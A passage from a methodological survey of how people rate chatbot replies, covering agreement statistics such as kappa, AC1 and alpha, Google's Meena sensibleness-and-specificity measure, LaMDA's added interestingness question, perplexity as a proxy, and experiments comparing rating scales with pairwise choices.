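Xie (2013) argues that AC1 is a better choice than kappa for unordered labels, but AC1 has a serious weakness for contextual fit because it can give careless raters a high score. If two crowd workers never read the replies and each click "yes" at random 90% of the time, they will agree on about 82% of items. Kappa is then 0, as it should be, but AC1 is 0.78, because its formula assumes that guessers say "yes" and "no" equally often. In Gwet's own extreme case, a coefficient near zero seems fair, because the raters disagreed on all seven items that either of them labelled "no".

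Gwet's analysis also helps to explain what kappa measures. Suppose two raters each label 95% of good replies and 95% of bad replies correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of items whatever the share of good replies, but the coefficients change:

| Replies that really fit | Kappa | AC1 | "No" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 80% | 0.73 | 0.85 | 83% |
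| 95% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 50% |
| 99% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 16% |

The raters are equally accurate in every row. In the last one, bad replies are so rare that most "no" labels are mistakes about good replies. Kappa falls because the labels have become a poor guide to which replies are bad, which is a problem for anyone who wants to find them. As chatbots improve and more of their replies make sense, kappa will tend to fall even if the raters are as accurate as before.

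Percentage agreement can differ greatly between two behaviours even when alpha is almost the same. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), three people judged whether each human-like behaviour was present in a chatbot's message. For explicit references to a relationship between the human and the AI, average agreement was 95.57% and alpha was 0.101. For empathy, average agreement was 55.57% and alpha was 0.111.

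We can calculate from these pairs of figures how often raters marked a behaviour as present. For relationship references, about 2.5% of labels were "present", and when one rater gave that label, a second agreed only about 12% of the time. For empathy, about half the labels were "present", and a second rater agreed with that label about 55% of the time. The raters thus agreed well that most messages contained no relationship reference, but poorly about which messages did. Neither the percentage nor alpha shows this on its own, so it would help if papers also reported the share of each label and the agreement on the rarer one.

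### Published figures for sense and specificity

Two chatbot studies asked five crowd workers whether each reply made sense in context and whether it was specific to that context. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Google's chatbot Meena. *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (Bae, Kwak and colleagues, 2022) describes a Korean system that talks with older people who live alone.

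| Study | Question | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Sensibleness | 76% | 0.42 |
| Meena | Specificity | 66% | 0.30 |
| Korean system | Sensibleness | 85.2% | 0.41 |
| Korean system | Specificity | 66.5% | 0.45 |

The two alphas for sensibleness are nearly equal, although the percentages are nine points apart. If both percentages are pairwise agreement, the Korean system's higher share of "yes" labels explains this, because it raises the agreement expected by chance. An agreement of 76% gives an alpha of 0.42 if about 71% of the labels were "yes". Chance agreement is then 0.71² + 0.29² ≈ 0.59, and (0.76 − 0.59) / 0.41 ≈ 0.42. For the Korean system, the same calculation gives 85% "yes" labels and a chance agreement of 0.75, so alpha is (0.852 − 0.75) / 0.25 ≈ 0.41.

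However, the 66.5% in the last row of the table can't be pairwise agreement on a yes/no label. Expected disagreement on such a label is at most 0.5, which occurs when the labels are evenly divided. Alpha could therefore be at most 1 − 0.335 / 0.5 = 0.33, but the published value is 0.45.

The Korean percentages may be the share of replies on which all five raters agreed. If so, 92% to 95% of the sensibleness labels and 76% to 86% of the specificity labels would have been "yes". This matches the study's results quite well, since by majority vote 94% of the system's replies were sensible and 77.5% were specific. Pairwise agreement on sensibleness would then be above 90%, making the contrast with Meena's 76% even larger, with the same alpha. Bae and colleagues call their agreement similar to Meena's, but the two percentages may not measure the same thing.

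Adiwardana and colleagues take their figures as a sign that specificity is more subjective than sense. The Korean alphas are slightly higher for specificity, so the evidence that people agree more about sense is weak.

### One rater or the average of five

Adiwardana and colleagues consider their agreement reasonable partly because they only use aggregated labels. This is a good argument, since an average of several raters is more reliable than any one of them. Averaging *k* independent ratings divides the variance of the noise by *k*. If R is the reliability of a single rating, the reliability of the average is given by the *Spearman-Brown formula*:

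R<sub>k</sub> = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With Meena's alpha of 0.30 for specificity, the formula gives 5 × 0.30 / (1 + 4 × 0.30) = 0.68 for five raters, and the alpha of 0.42 for sensibleness rises to 0.78. Specificity would need ten raters to reach 0.80. These results are approximate, because the formula is for numerical ratings and alpha only approximates an intraclass correlation when the labels are yes or no. They apply to the share of "yes" votes, not to a majority vote, which keeps less information.

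A paper can therefore report either 0.30 or 0.68 for the same labels. The first figure is the reliability of one person's label for a reply, and the second is the reliability of the raters' average for that reply.

The average for a whole system can be useful even when both numbers are low. Suppose raters label only 75% of replies correctly, whether the replies are good or bad. If 80% of one system's replies make sense and 90% of another's do, the raters will say "yes" to an average of 65% and 70%. Kappa would be only about 0.15, but the better system would still score higher. The errors halve the gap between the systems and make the labels more variable, so detecting it takes about seven times as many labels. This works only if raters make the same kinds of errors on both systems. More labels won't correct the comparison if, for example, one system writes more smoothly and raters tend to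 forgive smooth nonsense.

### Agreement on pairwise choices

When raters choose between two continuations, their agreement depends on how different the continuations are. If each rater independently prefers A with probability *p*, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If A is clearly better and *p* is 0.9, they agree 82% of the time. They agree 58% of the time if *p* is 0.7 and 50% if the continuations are equally good. When the order of the continuations is randomised, kappa in these three cases is 0.64, 0.16 and 0. Even attentive raters can therefore have a kappa near 0 when they compare two equally good systems.

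In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people judged which of two captions matched its picture better. When the captions were 2.57 points apart on average on an existing five-point rating, pairs of raters agreed 95% of the time and average kappa was 0.85. When both captions described the same picture and were 1.16 points apart, agreement was 90% and kappa 0.78. Minni and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the gap, but with only ten questions of each kind, the result is suggestive rather than conclusive. A researcher could raise agreement by choosing easier pairs, but the pairs that matter for comparing two good chatbots are usually the close ones.

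Ties make agreement even harder to compare between studies. Suppose two people judge 100 pairs and can choose A, B or a tie. They pick the same winner 50 times and opposite winners 10 times. On 30 pairs one picks a winner and the other calls a tie, and on 10 both call a tie. If A and B win equally often, there are at least four possible results:

| Treatment of ties | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
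| A tie is a third answer | 60% | 0.39 |
| A coin toss replaces each tie | 70% | 0.40 |
| A tie against a winner counts as half a match | 75% | 0.47 |
| Pairs with any tie drop out | 83% | 0.67 |

Dropping ties gives the highest figures because it removes the pairs that raters found hardest. The same happens when researchers turn ratings into choices. To compare ratings with choices, Minni and colleagues used only the pairs of captions to which a rater had given different scores. One rater had given seven of the ten captions a 1 and the other three a 5, so 24 of this rater's 45 possible pairs dropped out.

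### "Substantial" and "moderate"

Many papers attach a verbal label to a coefficient. A common scale, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, calls values up to 0.20 "slight", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above that "almost perfect". Other scales are stricter. Ibrahim and colleagues count an alpha below 0.67 as poor and one from 0.67 to 0.79 as moderate. Their raters reached 0.616 on whether a chatbot claimed to have a personal history, which is poor on the scale they use but substantial on Landis and Koch's.

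The cut-offs also don't depend on which coefficient the researcher chose. Farinas and colleagues describe agreement on correctness as "Substantial / moderate", with one word for alpha and one for kappa, although both are calculated from the same scores. In the table of raters who are always 95% accurate, kappa falls from "almost perfect" through "substantial" and "moderate" to "slight" as good replies become more common. A researcher using a fixed cut-off would therefore accept these raters when they judge a weak chatbot but reject them when they judge a strong one.

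The minimum acceptable agreement depends on what the labels are for. Removing individual bad replies from training data requires reliable labels for single replies, particularly the "no" labels, while ranking two systems requires enough labels to separate their averages. In both cases, raw label counts are more useful than an adjective describing the agreement, because readers can calculate any agreement coefficient from them.

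### What low agreement means

Hayes and Krippendorff hold that conclusions from coded data can be trusted only after the data have been shown to be reliable, so low agreement is a defect to fix before using the data. In *Agreement is overrated* (2019), Amidei and colleagues argue instead that low agreement is partly unavoidable because people vary in how they use and understand language, and that evaluators should report the correlation between raters as well as their agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise say that low values are not entirely unexpected for subjective social judgements.

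Low agreement can have at least three causes, and each calls for a different response.

Raters make mistakes. Son and colleagues found that two raters' scores differed by more than two points in 8.36% of cases. Often one of the raters had quickly given many answers the same score, or had taken more than 1,000 seconds when the average was about 150. They kept only answers whose two scores were at most one point apart. This removes careless work, but also answers that attentive people read differently, which makes people's opinions look more uniform than they are. Catch items and repeated items are better because they test each rater separately.

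When a question is vague, even careful raters can disagree because they read a word such as "logical" differently. Bae and colleagues suspect a similar problem with specificity, which they say covers both how particular a reply is and how closely it relates to what came before. Agreement seemed low for replies that had only one of these properties. Splitting the question in two might well help. If agreement rises after a question is reworded, vagueness was part of the problem.

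A better definition isn't always available or necessary, though, because people can share a standard that is hard to put into instructions. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well one language model could convey a concept to another in words. Some concepts, such as "comic voice", transferred poorly, but people had moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that the models struggled with.

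*People read the text differently.* Suppose a user writes that their dog has died, and a chatbot replies, "At least she isn't in pain any more." Some people will find this comforting and others brusque. If each gives the same answer a week later, neither carelessness nor forgetfulness explains the disagreement. Researchers call such differences *human label variation*. If 60% of people think the reply fits and 40% don't, two randomly chosen people agree only 52% of the time. Adding raters makes the estimate of the 60% more precise but doesn't produce a consensus. A majority vote of five would be "yes" 68% of the time and "no" otherwise, and neither label shows how divided people are.

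Low agreement does not by itself show that a task is subjective. It can come from noise in the ratings, from the question, or from differences in how raters read the text, and a single round of labels can't separate these causes because all three produce the same disagreements. An easy first step is to have the same people judge some items twice. If they often contradict themselves, their disagreements with each other are at least partly noise. If they are consistent but differ from each other, the cause is either the question or their reading of the text, and asking them for reasons may show which.

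### Agreement on a wrong answer

High agreement doesn't show that raters are right. Five people who know no physics may all accept the claim that water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain. Spangher and colleagues point out that raters can agree perfectly by giving everything the same label or by following the same wrong rule. Chance correction guards against the first but not the second, so alpha is 1 if every rater marks long replies as sensible and short ones as not sensible.

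Averaging doesn't remove an error that all raters share, and the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average, assumes that raters err independently. Suppose the ratings of a set of replies contain three parts with equal variance: the quality of the reply, an error that all raters share, such as a preference for a confident tone, and each rater's own noise. The intraclass correlation counts the shared error together with quality, so a single rating has a reliability of 2/3. With five raters, reliability rises to 0.91, but quality accounts for only 45% of the variance in the average rating. That share stays below half however many raters are added.

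To detect such an error, researchers have to compare the ratings with a different kind of evidence. For a factual claim or a proof step, they can check whether it is correct or ask an expert. For chat, they can insert test replies that read well but contradict an earlier message, and count how many raters notice.

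## Evaluations of chatbots for sensibleness and specificity

When Google built the chatbot Meena in 2020, Adiwardana and colleagues needed a measure of conversation that crowd workers could understand and apply quickly. They tried various questions before testing any chatbot and kept two, because extra questions added no information and more subjective ones lowered agreement between the workers.

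### Sense first, then specificity

A worker first decides whether the reply makes sense in its context. Workers are told to use common sense and to reject a reply if anything about it seems off, such as its being "confusing, illogical, out of context, or factually wrong". If the reply passes, the worker decides whether it is specific to the context. If someone says that they love tennis, the reply "That's nice" makes sense but is not specific, because it would suit dozens of other remarks. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is specific. A reply that makes no sense is automatically counted as not specific.

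A chatbot's *sensibleness* is the percentage of its replies that make sense, and its *specificity* is the percentage that are specific. The overall score, the *Sensibleness and Specificity Average* (SSA), is the mean of the two.

To show why raters should also be asked about specificity, Adiwardana and colleagues wrote a trivial program called GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% of those from DialoGPT, a Microsoft model that can hold a conversation, though clumsily. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, while 39% of DialoGPT's were. Averaging the two percentages gives 35% for GenericBot and 51% for DialoGPT, which correctly ranks DialoGPT higher.

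GenericBot's failures show that raters paid some attention to the context. They accepted its "I don't know" as an answer to a question about a favourite island, but rejected it as a reply to a *Game of Thrones* fan who had just said, "Haha yea, how can I not?"

### Fixed contexts and live conversations

In the static evaluation, every chatbot replies to the same 1,477 contexts, and five crowd workers label each reply. Adiwardana and colleagues began with 315 opening lines, some from transcripts of the Loebner Prize, a contest for humanlike chatbots, and extended these into 500 contexts of two turns and 662 of three. Some contexts test consistency. In one, a speaker says they like science fiction films and is asked to name a favourite, so the reply "I don't like movies" would not make sense.

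The longer contexts build on the shorter ones, so the 1,477 items are not all independent. The items are mostly small talk, and none requires the chatbot to do a sum or give a fact such as the speed of a cheetah.

In the interactive evaluation, crowd workers chat with the system about anything they like and label each of its replies. Each system has 100 conversations of 14 to 28 turns, and half the turns are the chatbot's, which gives at least 700 labelled replies per system. Unlike the judges in a Turing test, the workers know from the start that they are talking to a chatbot.

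Fixed-context and live evaluations can rank chatbots differently. DialoGPT scored 51% on the fixed contexts, against 44% for Cleverbot, an older chatbot, but in live conversation it scored 48% against Cleverbot's 56%. Adiwardana and colleagues suggest that Cleverbot could steer live conversations towards familiar topics. Cleverbot also handles greetings and goodbyes well, and these make up much of a conversation in which the chatbot may speak only seven times. Some of its gain therefore probably came from easier contexts that it had helped to create.

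Raters can find faults in live conversations that they can't find in a context of three turns. About a third of the conversations with an early version of Meena contained repeated turns towards the end. In one of them, Meena said it would love to go to Japan in reply to five messages, one of which accused it of lying.

### How Meena compared with people

The early version of Meena scored 72% in live conversation. A better way of picking words raised this to 74%, and a rule against repeating earlier turns brought the full version to 79%. People talking to each other scored 86%. On sensibleness alone, people scored 97%, short of 100% because they sometimes misunderstand each other, miss a joke or lack shared background.

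The seven-point gap between Meena and people is less certain than it looks, because their replies were labelled in different ways. The workers who chatted with Meena labelled its replies themselves. Company volunteers held the conversations between people, and five other workers then voted on each turn. Majority voting raises high percentages. If each of five workers independently gives a reply a positive label 85% of the time, the majority does so 97% of the time. Voting may therefore have somewhat inflated the score for people relative to Meena's.

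The live results for the other systems show how sensibleness and specificity combine in the score. XiaoIce is a Chinese companion chatbot, and Mitsuku had won the Loebner Prize five times. The last column, the share of sensible replies that are specific, is calculated from the published percentages.

| | Sensible | Specific | SSA | Specific, among sensible replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoIce | 45% | 17% | 31% | 38% |
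| DialoGPT | 57% | 39% | 48% | 68% |
| Mitsuku | 72% | 40% | 56% | 56% |
| Cleverbot | 68% | 45% | 56% | 66% |
| People | 97% | 75% | 86% | 77% |

DialoGPT's specificity score in the second column is about half that of people, mostly because the scoring counts replies that don't make sense as not specific. Among replies that did make sense, 68% of DialoGPT's were specific, compared with 77% of people's.

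If *S* is sensibleness and *c* is the last column, then

SSA = (S + S × c) / 2 = S × (1 + c) / 2

A reply that makes no sense therefore lowers a chatbot's score twice as much as a vague one. That may well be the right penalty, but it is not obvious from the phrase "average of sensibleness and specificity". Publishing *c* as well would show whether a chatbot with a low specificity score is vague or often makes no sense.

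### Looking human, and predicting human text

To check the score, Adiwardana and colleagues asked other raters more directly whether a reply looked like something a person might say in that context. Systems with a higher SSA also did better on this question. A linear fit on SSA explained 96% of the variation between systems (R² = 0.96), compared with 89% for specificity alone and 99% for sensibleness alone. Adding specificity therefore did not improve the match with humanlikeness. The case for asking about specificity rests on GenericBot and on the dullness of vague replies.

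The more ambitious claim was that a computer could estimate SSA without any raters, from a model's *perplexity*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that people wrote:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(token<sub>i</sub> | preceding tokens))

A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity is better, and the best Meena model reached 10.2. Across versions of Meena with different sizes, designs and amounts of training, perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in live SSA and 94% in static SSA.

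All these versions were trained on the same kind of data and picked their words in the same way. Other results in the study show that perplexity alone does not determine the score. The changes that raised Meena's score from 72% to 79% did not alter the trained model, so its perplexity stayed the same. Generating 20 candidate replies and keeping the most probable one, instead of generating only one, added about ten points, also with no change in perplexity. Keeping the most probable of 400 candidates made sensibleness worse.

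The most probable reply may not make sense. A search for highly probable replies to "Why do you like the ocean?" produced "Why don't you like the ocean?" and "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean."

Bae and colleagues, who built the Korean chatbot for older people living alone, provide a clearer counterexample. They compared three ways of getting replies from a language model by having testers chat with each version and flag replies that made no sense.

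| Method | Perplexity on good replies | Perplexity on bad replies | Replies that made no sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with an example | 2.65 | 2.74 | 16.1% |
| Training on good replies | 2.07 | 2.47 | 3.6% |
| Training on good replies and against bad ones | 2.48 | 46.70 | 3.3% |

The third version predicted good replies only slightly better than the first, but produced about a fifth as much nonsense. Training against bad replies mainly changed the probability of bad text, which perplexity on good text does not measure. The difference between 3.6% and 3.3% could be due to chance.

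A related method uses one model to score another's replies by calculating how probable each reply is as the next turn. *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues, 2024) used DialoGPT to score ten chatbots that answer from a Wikipedia passage. On a scale where DialoGPT's own replies score 1, replies written by people scored 0.297, and none of the chatbots scored lower. The method is hard to trust as a measure of conversational fit because it ranked people last or joint last.

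Chawla and colleagues then had a program repeatedly revise the plans behind the replies to raise a combined score for probability and faithfulness to the passage. One user had asked whether iguanas have teeth and whether their bite hurts. The original reply expressed uncertainty and gave a fact about iguanas' length. After the revisions, it became "yes they can range in length including their tail".

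Chawla and colleagues suspect that revised replies became short and bland because DialoGPT assigns such phrases a high probability. Human ratings of fit fell for all three types of plan they tested, but by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and similar averages in the study had standard errors of about 0.017. The probability score rose for only one of the three. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that aiming for high probability makes replies worse.

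### LaMDA's third question

By 2022 Google had a chat model about 50 times the size of Meena. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, found that asking whether a reply was sensible and specific no longer captured what made it good. For example, a model asked how to throw a ball might answer that you pick up the ball and throw it, which is sensible and specific but useless.

They therefore added a third question, whether the reply is *interesting*. A reply is interesting if it would probably catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or if it is insightful, unexpected or witty. Five workers answer "yes", "no" or "maybe" to each question, and a reply meets a criterion if at least three answer "yes". Workers see the question about specificity only after answering "yes" to sense, and the question about interest only after answering "yes" to specificity. Skipped questions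 count as "no".

Thoppilan and colleagues print their instructions to raters in full, including the rule "If in doubt, choose Does not make sense." Raters who are in doubt must also answer the other two questions against the reply. They have to assume that the context contains everything the two speakers have ever said to each other, so they can't excuse an odd reply by imagining a private joke. These rules should make raters more consistent, but they also make the score depend partly on how often raters feel unsure.

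On Meena's 1,477 contexts, the largest LaMDA model scored as follows before and after training on human labels:

| | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| After | 92.3% | 79.0% | 25.7% |

Training on labels improved sensibleness much more than increasing the model's size did. Before that training, the model with 2 billion parameters scored 76.6% on sensibleness, less than four percentage points below the one with 137 billion.

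However, LaMDA's training labels were answers to the same three questions. LaMDA learned to predict how workers would rate a reply, then used these predictions to choose among its own candidate replies. The final scores therefore show that LaMDA learned what such workers accept. They are a weaker test of good conversation than scores on a question the model had never trained on.

Raters checked facts in a separate task, with different contexts and a search tool. They judged whether a reply was understandable, whether it made factual claims, and whether those claims were correct. Statements about the chatbot's invented life, such as having baked three cakes last week, did not count as factual claims. Known sources supported the claims in 73.2% of LaMDA's replies that made factual claims, a percentage called *groundedness*.

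An exchange about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne shows why a separate check of factual accuracy is useful. LaMDA's first draft praised Gascoigne's later work and added that she had inspired Miró. The remark is on topic, specific and interesting, but according to the paper's dates, Miró's active years ended in the late 1960s, before Gascoigne had held a solo exhibition.

Under a literal reading of the instructions, a rater who isn't sure about Miró should choose "does not make sense". A sensibleness of 92.3% would be surprising if raters had applied this rule to every claim they couldn't vouch for. The two percentages come from different contexts, and a claim without a source may still be true, but the figures suggest that raters seldom treated "makes sense" as a question about facts. Later experiments test directly how often people notice factual errors.

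### One label for several faults

"Does not make sense" covers very different problems. A user asks Meena to imagine a bird flying indoors, and Meena's reply includes the question "Is it indoors or outdoors?" Someone names Fiji as their favourite island, and Cleverbot answers, "I would have guessed 666." Meena recommends the films *12 Angry Men* and *In Bruges*, and when the user asks who the main characters are, it names Kristen Stewart and Ben Affleck.

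All three replies fail under the instructions, but for different reasons. Meena's reply in the first case doesn't account for a detail of the context, Cleverbot's has no connection to the context, and the answer about the films fits the question but is false. A rater needs only the context to catch the first two failures, but needs some knowledge of cinema to catch the third. Two chatbots could therefore have the same sensibleness score even if one often gives replies that don't fit the context and the other often gives false ones, and their developers would need to fix different problems.

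Adiwardana and colleagues suggest splitting sensibleness into parts such as logical consistency, consistent personality, common sense, relevance and basic factual correctness. Raters would then have to answer more questions per reply, and they might agree less on some of them. A compromise is to keep the single question and ask for a reason only when a reply fails. If 90% of replies pass, this adds one question for every ten replies.

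Weighting sensibleness and specificity equally is also a choice. Mitsuku and Cleverbot tie at 56% with equal weights, but Mitsuku would lead by 64% to 62% if sensibleness counted three times as much as specificity. Thoppilan and colleagues give sensibleness three times the weight of either specificity or interest when LaMDA picks a reply, although all three count equally in the published average. GenericBot's position below DialoGPT depends less on the weights, since GenericBot would overtake DialoGPT only if sensibleness made up more than 83% of the score.

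More specificity is not always better. In one of Bae and colleagues' examples, the Korean chatbot wishes the user a nice day, the user says "Alright", and the chatbot says it will call later. All five raters found this reply sensible but only two found it specific, even though it is a good way to end a phone call. People in the Meena study were specific in only 75% of their live turns, so a chatbot that scored 100% would be more specific than people are in conversation.

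### When nearly every reply makes sense

In 2022, the Korean chatbot scored 94% for sensibleness, already close to the 95.5% for people. The gap in specificity was larger, at 77.5% against 83.0%. A study would need roughly 3,500 independent replies each from the chatbot and from people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-point difference in sensibleness, and about 830 each for the 5.5-point difference in specificity.

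Because so few replies fail, the result also depends heavily on how raters report failures. When testers chatted with the Korean system and pressed a button to correct bad replies, they flagged 1.9% as not making sense. When five independent workers voted on replies from other conversations, 6% failed. The second rate is about three times the first, a far bigger difference than the one between the chatbot and people. Testers may have let small oddities pass to keep the conversation going, or the conversations may have differed.

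In the study by Chawla and colleagues, the systems' sensibleness scores differed little. Three quite different models averaged between 0.842 and 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 1, with standard errors of about 0.013. Specificity varied more, from 0.718 to 0.770 across four models.

Part of the reason is that "sensible" and "specific" had changed meaning. Chawla and colleagues took their questions from LaMDA but turned the yes/no answers into five-point scales and moved contextual fit from sensibleness to specificity. "Sensible" meant mainly that a reply was clear and understandable. "Specific" meant that it also followed from what the user had said, so a reply lost points for ignoring a question or abruptly changing the subject. The remark about the Italian origin of "penne", sent to someone whose pasta won't soften, fails Meena's test for sensibleness, but under the later definitions it is sensible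 and only lacks specificity.

This version has the advantage of measuring contextual fit where systems still differ. But "not specific" now covers both vague and irrelevant replies, just as "does not make sense" covered several faults before. "Sensibleness" scores from 2020 and 2024 are therefore not comparable, even when both studies cite the same source.

### Questions in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations usually ask about "coherence", and often ask a language model instead of a person, or both. *OpeNLGauge* (2025), an automatic method that uses language models as annotators, defines coherence in dialogue as the extent to which a reply is "a meaningful continuation of previous dialogue", including whether it agrees in logic and style with the speaker's own earlier replies. Relevance is a separate criterion. The two definitions overlap, but they separate contradictions from changes of subject,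 which Meena's first question does not.

*Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (2026) uses a much looser criterion: "The chat should be coherent." Its human raters received essentially the same instructions as GPT-4, which makes people and model easier to compare but leaves both without a definition of "coherent."

*Model vs. User* (2026), which studies whether a model's values or the user's prevail in long conversations, uses a model judge to score coherence out of 100. Gibberish, completely off-topic replies and failures to respond score below 25, while a short, well-formed reply can score 85 or more. The rubric combines consistency with grammar, vocabulary and fluency but doesn't require specificity, so a generic reply such as "That's nice" would probably score very well. The score can be used to detect a model that has broken down, but not to compare how well two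 working models follow a conversation.

A more promising approach is to judge whole conversations rather than single replies. If one chatbot makes sense in 98% of its replies and another in 94%, and failures are independent, then 82% of the first chatbot's ten-reply conversations will contain no failure, compared with 54% of the second's. These figures are closer to what a user experiences, especially when a single bad step can ruin a task. The wider gap does not make a study more sensitive, however, because ten replies now give only one result.

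*Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) applies this idea to coding agents that talk with a user while fixing software. It scores coherence on two criteria. *Local coherence* requires every turn to follow logically from the preceding messages, without leaving the task or repeating anything. *Global coherence* requires the turns together to move the conversation towards a solution, which includes asking for clarification when necessary and ending properly. An agent gets 3 points for meeting both criteria, 2 for one and 1 for neither. A score of 2 doesn't show which criterion the agent failed, so an agent that makes one stray remark on the way to a solution scores the same as one whose turns all follow logically but make no progress.

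Human raters found significant differences in coherence between 51 pairs of systems, compared with 42 pairs for how natural the agents sounded. Coherence ratings can evidently still separate systems when the question covers progress as well as sense. Coherence was also harder for the model judge, which put all 42 pairs in the same order as people on naturalness but only 43 of the 51 on coherence. Its chance-corrected agreement with people on individual scores was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence.

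## Experiments comparing rating scales with pairwise choice

Crowd workers labelled Meena's replies without seeing what another chatbot would have said. In *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019), raters instead read two whole conversations side by side, each between a person and a different chatbot. The people's messages appeared in grey so that raters would concentrate on the chatbots. Raters chose the better chatbot by answering one question, such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", and could add a short reason. The first comparison was an attention check in which one speaker was obviously better.

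### A question that raters agree on

Li and colleagues tested 13 wordings of the question. About 20 people answered each wording about a hand-picked pair of conversations, in which one speaker was human and the other a weak, repetitive chatbot. When raters had to call one speaker interesting and the other boring, 86.7% gave the same answer, compared with 69.6% when they were asked "Which speaker is more boring to talk to?" For each quality, they kept one of the wordings that produced the most agreement.

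This is a sensible check, because if raters disagree on an obvious case, the question probably won't work on a hard one. But with 20 raters per wording, the 17-point gap has a standard error of about 13 points, so it could be due to chance. The questions also covered only how engaging, interesting, human or knowledgeable a speaker was, not whether the replies made sense.

Li and colleagues then compared their results with earlier studies in which raters had scored the same systems on a Likert scale. The PersonaChat systems play an assigned character, and the Wizard of Wikipedia systems discuss a topic in depth. Each set includes human speakers as one of the systems.

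| Systems and question | Pairs compared both ways | Significant with ratings | Significant with choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia, engaging | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| PersonaChat, engaging | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| PersonaChat, interesting | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| PersonaChat, human | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In total, pairwise choice separated 17 of the 25 pairs and rating scales separated 15. This small advantage may not come from the format, since the earlier studies used different raters.

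Conversations with people take time to collect, so Li and colleagues also let each chatbot talk to itself. With these *self-chats*, choices separated all nine PersonaChat pairs on engagement. However, a chatbot from Hugging Face quickly broke down when it talked to itself. It won 55% of its comparisons with a simple baseline when both talked to people, but only 26% with self-chats. A method can therefore produce more significant results and still put two chatbots in the wrong order.

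### Agreement on an anchored scale

Santhanam and Shaikh (2019), in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output*, compared four formats for judging single replies. They took 50 conversations from Reddit, each with replies from three chatbots and one from a person. For each format, 40 crowd workers judged readability, which is close to fluency, and coherence, which here meant keeping to the topic of the conversation. The formats were:

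- *Likert rating:* a score from 1 to 6.
- *Fixed anchor:* the human reply counts as 100, and the rater gives each chatbot reply a number from 0 to 999 relative to it.
- *Calculated anchor:* the same, except that a program calculates the value of the human reply.
- *Ranking:* the rater orders the replies from best to worst.

The table gives two versions of the intraclass correlation, one that counts differences in strictness as disagreement and one that ignores them. The last column gives the correlation between the two qualities.

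| Format | Coherence, strictness counted | Coherence, strictness ignored | Readability, strictness counted | Readability with coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likert rating | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Fixed anchor | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Calculated anchor | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Ranking | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Raters using Likert scales agreed least on both qualities when differences in strictness counted as disagreement. When those differences were ignored, Likert ratings were slightly more reliable for coherence than ranking or the calculated anchor. Much of the disagreement therefore came from some raters being stricter than others, which does little harm if every rater judges every chatbot. Ranking can't show differences in strictness, because every rater has to use each rank equally often.

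When Santhanam and Shaikh split the raters into faster and slower workers, the correlations fell in every format. The correlations therefore seem to describe the average rating of a whole group. If so, by the Spearman-Brown formula, one person's judgement of coherence has a reliability of only 0.08 on the Likert scale, 0.09 with ranking and 0.22 with the fixed anchor.

The last column weakens the case for the fixed anchor, which otherwise looks clearly best. Raters who used it gave readable replies high scores for coherence too, while Likert ratings of the same replies showed almost no such link. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect that raters relied too heavily on the anchor. Perhaps the raters were scoring one overall impression, such as how close a reply came to the human one. They could then agree very well without distinguishing fluency from contextual fit, so a study of contextual fit should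 not choose its format by agreement alone. The anchored formats also took longer, averaging about 43 minutes compared with 33 for the other two.

### Five methods and three pairs of chatbots

Smith and colleagues tested whether the best method depends on how two chatbots differ. They compared the chatbot BlenderBot, which has 2.7 billion parameters, with three variants:

- *Length:* the same model without the rule that every reply must have at least 20 tokens.
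- *Size:* a version with 90 million parameters.
- *Training:* a version that had learned from Reddit posts but not from dialogue datasets. Its replies generally made less sense in context.

One study used five methods to evaluate chatbots. In three of them, raters chose between two replies at every turn, between two finished conversations with people, or between two self-chats. In the other two, raters talked to a single chatbot, gave each of its replies yes/no labels, and then rated the whole conversation on a Likert scale. All the raters judged how preferable or engaging, how human and how interesting the chatbots were.

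To convert ratings into win rates, Smith and colleagues repeatedly drew one rating for each chatbot and counted how often BlenderBot's was higher. The table shows BlenderBot's lowest and highest win rates across the three questions. Two rows use the same per-turn choices, pooled in different ways.

| Method | Length | Size | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice at every turn, winner takes all | 74–84% | 49–55% | 85–93% |
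| Choice at every turn, plain average | 63–68% | 48–51% | 71–81% |
| Choice between conversations with people | 77–85% | 56–61% | 54–70% |
| Choice between self-chats | 73–83% | 55–57% | 61–66% |
| Yes/no label at every turn | 52–60% | 52–59% | 60–64% |
| Likert rating at the end | 58–65% | 60–66% | 70–73% |

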